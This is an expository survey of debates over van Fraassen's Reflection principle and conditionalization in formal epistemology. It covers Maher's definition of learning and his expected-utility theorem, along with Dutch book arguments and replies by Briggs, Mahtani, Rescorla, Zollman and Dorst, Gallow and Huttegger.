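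The difference between the two shifts doesn't depend on whether they come from a drug or from testimony. If Persi has no idea how the coin will land, but is so persuasive that you would believe him anyway, talking to him is no better than taking the drug. And taking the drug would be a way to learn the result if a benevolent genie were going to make the coin match whatever the drug made you believe.

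Maher therefore proposes, following a suggestion of Skyrms's, that you regard a shift as a learning experience exactly when you satisfy Reflection for that shift. Let p be your present credences, q the credences you might come to have, and R the proposition that you will come to have them. You regard the shift from p to q as learning if and only if

p(A | R) = q(A), for every proposition A.

Even when this condition fails, you may learn something. You think you would learn the difference between p and your present credences on the supposition that R is true. In the case of the drug, you would learn that you had taken it, but nothing about the coin.

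This definition blocks an obvious defence of Reflection, which is to limit it to "reasonable" shifts in belief, as Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1988. If a shift is reasonable because of its cause, such as testimony, then the persuasive but ignorant Persi is a counterexample. If "reasonable" just means that you regard the shift as learning, then Reflection is trivial, because nobody could violate it.

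Learning in Maher's sense doesn't require new evidence. Suppose you don't know the square root of 289, but you expect that you would settle on a number if you thought long enough, and you trust whatever number you would reach. You satisfy Reflection for this change in belief, so you regard it as learning, even though you will have observed nothing new when you arrive at 17.

### Which shifts should you bring about?

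Violating Reflection only means distrusting credences that you might come to have. Maher sees nothing irrational in that, but he thinks it is often irrational to do something that would give you those credences.

Suppose a bookie lets you bet on the coin. You win $1 if you call it correctly and lose $2 if you don't. Your credence in heads is 1/2, so you decline. If you took the drug, you would become certain of one result and bet on it. By your present credences, that bet is just a random guess, so taking the drug is worth

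1/2 × $1 - 1/2 × $2 = -$0.50.

You should refuse the drug, even if it is free and harmless. If you satisfied Reflection, you would have to expect the drug to win you $1 for certain.

Maher generalizes this result in a theorem that compares two acts, which we can call the risky act and the safe act. The risky act might lead to a shift that violates Reflection. The theorem has five conditions:

1. Any shift that follows the safe act satisfies Reflection.
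2. The acts affect your expected utility only by changing which later choices look best to you. Neither act brings its own reward or penalty, or changes your later options.
3. If the risky act would teach you anything about the facts that matter to your later choices, the safe act would teach you the same thing.
4. Neither act has any causal influence on those facts.
5. Neither act is evidence for anything that it has no tendency to cause.

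If you know that all five conditions hold, the safe act has at least as much expected utility as the risky act.

In the proof, you judge your later choices by your present credences on the supposition that the shift has happened. After the safe act, your actual credences will match these, so you will choose the option that you now think best. After the risky act, you may choose by different credences. You learn the same things about the relevant facts from either act, so you judge both choices by the same standard, and the choice you make after the risky act can't be better than the one you make after the safe act. The proof then averages over all the shifts that might occur.

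When the conditions fail, it can be rational to bring about a shift that violates Reflection. Suppose you have no doubt that a god grants endless happiness to everyone who is certain that pigs can fly, and to nobody else. A drug would make you certain that they can. You don't think taking it would give you any evidence about pigs, but you have an excellent reason to take it. The second condition fails because the belief brings a reward.

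The third condition fails in another version of the Persi case. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows how the coin will land, but you know that you would be certain of whatever he told you. The shift violates Reflection because you would become overconfident, but you would still bet better than by guessing.

| Before the bet | Chance of winning, by your present credences | Expected gain |
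|---|---|---|
| Do neither | You don't bet | $0 |
| Take the drug | 50% | -$0.50 |
| Talk to Persi | 90% | +$0.70 |

Hearing Persi's answer and remaining only 90% sure of it would be at least as good, but you don't have that option. How much your overconfidence matters depends on the stakes. If a wrong call cost $20 instead of $2, talking to Persi would have an expected value of -$1.10, because you would be too sure of his answer to decline the bet.

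### Conditionalization as a special case

Conditionalization tells you what to believe after learning E and nothing else. On Maher's definition, you think you would learn E and nothing else if p(A | R) = p(A | E) for every A. If you also satisfy Reflection for the shift, then

q(A) = p(A | R) = p(A | E),

so you conditionalize. If you violate Reflection, q differs from p(A | R) for some A, and you don't conditionalize. Conditionalization therefore amounts to the rule that when you learn E and nothing else, you should not bring about a shift that violates Reflection.

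By Maher's theorem, you can always conditionalize without losing expected utility when other things are equal. But his exceptions to Reflection are also exceptions to conditionalization, because in both cases you do better by a shift in credence that violates it. When you take the drug that makes you certain that pigs can fly, you learn only that you took it, and conditionalizing on that would leave your credence in flying pigs close to zero. When you talk to Persi, you learn only what he said, and conditionalizing on that would make you 90% sure of it.

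Maher rejects Lewis's Dutch book argument for conditionalization for the same reason he rejects the one for Reflection. Skyrms's argument, which uses a persistent bookie, meets that objection but doesn't cover these exceptions. In his model, the agent can choose to conditionalize and nobody rewards her for holding a particular belief, so his result and Maher's theorem are consistent.

The difference between learning and getting evidence explains how van Fraassen could defend Reflection while denying that rationality requires conditionalization. He thought that someone deliberating about her evidence might have an unpredictable insight that leaves her with credences different from her old credences conditional on that evidence. Maher agrees that this can be rational, since a rule that let only new evidence change your credences would also rule out changing them by working out the square root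 of 289. But if you satisfy Reflection, the insight is part of what you learned, so you still conditionalize on everything you learned. On Maher's reading, endorsing Reflection commits van Fraassen to this version of conditionalization.

### Self-doubt or incoherence?

Many philosophers find Reflection implausible but want to keep conditionalization, so they need to explain why a Dutch book discredits people who violate conditionalization but not people who violate Reflection. Briggs (2009) does this in *Distorted Reflection* by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent. Someone who merely believes that she has both of these beliefs doubts herself, and she may be wrong about what she believes. Similarly, Briggs thinks that people who fail to conditionalize are incoherent over time, while people who violate Reflection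 only suspect that they will be.

Briggs tests for incoherence by taking the bets the agent actually accepts and working out what they would pay in other possible situations, including ones where her credences would have been different. The bets reveal incoherence only if they lose money in every situation. If Maher's drinker accepts b1 and stays sober, she loses 1. But if she had got drunk and been unable to drive safely, b1 would have paid her 2. The second bet, b2, doesn't count because she never actually accepted it. By this test, she is only self-doubting.

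Lewis's agent, by contrast, is incoherent. Briggs adopts Lewis's assumption that the agent can't be mistaken about whether E is true, and so considers only situations in which what she learned is true. If she learns that E is false, she loses 1/8 on her three tickets in every such situation. If she learns that E is true, she loses 1/8 on the tickets and the later sale together, whether or not A is true.

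Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that the same assumption can make a violation of Reflection look incoherent too. Suppose the agent will know her later credence. This knowledge is then part of her evidence, so the test must ignore situations in which her credence is different. In the remaining situations, the Reflection book always loses her money.

Mahtani thinks this verdict is wrong. Suppose you are eating spaghetti and suspect that you will later forget it. Your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight would then be only 0.1, because you know that you have it for 10% of your dinners. It is reasonable to distrust that later credence now, and that distrust doesn't become incoherent just because you will know what the credence is.

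In correspondence with Mahtani, Briggs accepted that such an agent is incoherent, on the grounds that a true conditionalizer must be certain that she will conditionalize. Mahtani replies that this requirement is too strict. Suppose a chess master tells a spectator that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly and correctly works out which player it is, but isn't completely sure of her reasoning. It would be harsh to call her incoherent for that. Mahtani concludes that the two Dutch book arguments either both succeed or both fail, and that they probably both fail.

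The objection doesn't affect Briggs's replacement for Reflection, which follows from the axioms of probability:

p(A | q(A) = r) = r - expected overconfidence.

If you are certain that you will conditionalize on true evidence, your expected overconfidence is 0, and you should satisfy Reflection. The drinker's expected overconfidence is 1, so her credence that she can drive safely, supposing that she will be drunk and certain that she can, should be 0. In the Persi case, Briggs puts expected overconfidence at 0.05 instead of Maher's 0.1, because even if Persi doesn't know the result, he will guess correctly half the time. On Briggs's figure, talking to him is worth $0.85.

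### A bookie who makes mistakes

Rescorla separates the two principles by dropping the assumption that the bookie knows the agent's later credences. Suppose the drinker gets drunk and becomes certain that she can drive, but the bookie thinks she still has doubts. He doesn't offer b2, so her loss is not guaranteed, because she keeps the 2 she won on b1 if she can't drive safely.

A defender of the Dutch book could reply that the agent will know her own credences, and that the bookie should know whatever she knows. Rescorla denies that a rational person must always know her own credences. For example, a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty might convince himself that he thinks the client's guilt is unlikely.

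Lewis's book has a similar weakness, since the agent and the bookie could both be wrong about E. Rescorla shows how to repair it. Instead of waiting to learn whether E is true, the bookie always offers to buy a ticket on A that is void unless E is true. If the agent is certain of E, she sells it for 1/2 as before. If she is certain that E is false, she expects the sale to be void, so she accepts it as fair. If E is true, the sale goes ahead and she loses 1/8 overall, even if both of them were certain that E was false. If E is false, the sale is void and she loses 1/8 on her first three tickets.

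Rescorla also proves that no book of this kind works against someone who conditionalizes, even if she violates Reflection. But such a person can be oddly mistaken about what she believes. If she violates Reflection for r and becomes certain that her new credence in A is r, conditionalizing on this gives her some other credence in A.

This result gives Maher's drinker little protection, because she doesn't conditionalize. Let E be "I have had ten drinks". Her present credence that she can drive safely, given E, is 0, but after ten drinks it will be 1. A bookie can use the repaired book to exploit this difference without having to know what she believes when she is drunk.

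Rescorla's argument does not involve foresight. He assumes that the agent accepts any bet that is fair or favourable on its own, whereas Maher's agent would refuse the first bets if doing so prevented the later one. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

In 2023 the journal *Noûs* published Rescorla's paper with a reply, van Fraassen's *Reflection and Conditionalization*. Van Fraassen appeals to the practical demands of having coherent credences and a policy for updating them to defend principles that Rescorla rejects. He allows that Rescorla's results are valuable on the border between formal epistemology and theories of cognition. Zollman and Dorst report his argument that someone who didn't know her own credences could find herself saying that rain is 40% likely but that she has no idea how likely she thinks it is. They answer that this sounds absurd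 only because we assume she knows that her words reliably express her credence. It would be quite normal to say that you aren't sure what you think but would guess 40%.

Their own analysis, published in final form in 2025, also depends on how reliably a person's behaviour reveals her credences. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. She will become certain of heads if it does, but her credence will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected later credence in heads is therefore 0.75, which violates Reflection. Today the bookie pays her 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. If her price is still 0.50 tomorrow, he sells her two such tickets at that price. She loses 0.50 whichever way the coin lands.

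If she doesn't know her own credences, she may be able to avoid a sure loss. When she notices that she is about to offer a price of 0.50, she can infer that the coin landed tails, since heads would have made her certain. She then corrects her credence and no longer violates Reflection. Zollman and Dorst conclude that such violations can persist only if something, such as random noise between what she believes and what she does, stops her from learning her credences from her behaviour. They also show that a bookie who has to fix all his offers in advance can't guarantee that she loses.

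The drinker can't use this defence, because when she is drunk she will know that she is certain she can drive. Zollman and Dorst count agents as incoherent if they know their own credences and still violate Reflection. But in their scenarios the agent must trade at her posted prices or accept every bet that is fair or favourable, so she can't look ahead and refuse a bet because of what will follow.

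### Starting from Reflection

Conditionalizing can itself violate Reflection and lead to a sure loss. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* (2019), points out that Lewis's argument assumes that the things the agent might learn exclude one another. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind door 1, 2 or 3, and a host will truthfully tell you either that it isn't behind door 1 or that it isn't behind door 3. If you conditionalize on his statement, your credence in door 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever he says. A bookie can buy a ticket on door 2 from you today for 1/3 and sell it back to you tomorrow for 1/2.

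On Maher's definition, you would learn both that the host's statement is true and that he chose to make it. If he chooses at random when the prize is behind door 2, taking his choice into account leaves your credence in door 2 at 1/3. You then satisfy both Reflection and Maher's version of conditionalization.

Some recent work treats Reflection as the more basic principle. According to *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), coherence supports Reflection, but coherence doesn't require a gambler to conditionalize without further assumptions. Lewis's Dutch book, for instance, assumes that the agent announces in advance how she will update. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that your expected later credence should equal your present one, and argue from it that you should update by the laws of probability. *Measuring Coherence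 in Predictive Models* (2026) applies Lewis's Dutch book to predictive models by comparing a model's present price for a bet with its expected price after an update.

However, your expected later credence in a single proposition can equal your current credence even when you aren't learning. Maher's coin drug is equally likely to make you certain of heads or of tails, so your expected later credence in heads is 1/2, the same as your credence now.

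Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) defends the principle for people who expect to update rationally. He treats a Dutch book as a way to diagnose a fault in how someone expects to update, not as a guide to what she should do about it. He also gives an argument that doesn't involve betting. Suppose your present credence in A, conditional on your having credence 0.8 in A tomorrow, is 0.6. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, you expect an inaccuracy of 0.28 from a credence of 0.8 and 0.24 from a credence of 0.6, so by your present credences you would do better to hold 0.6 in that case.

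This lets Huttegger avoid the emptiness Maher found in Jeffrey's proposal, because he can explain rational updating in terms of expected accuracy without mentioning Reflection. He doesn't ask the drinker to change her sober opinion. The Dutch book correctly shows that she expects to update badly, which she already knew.
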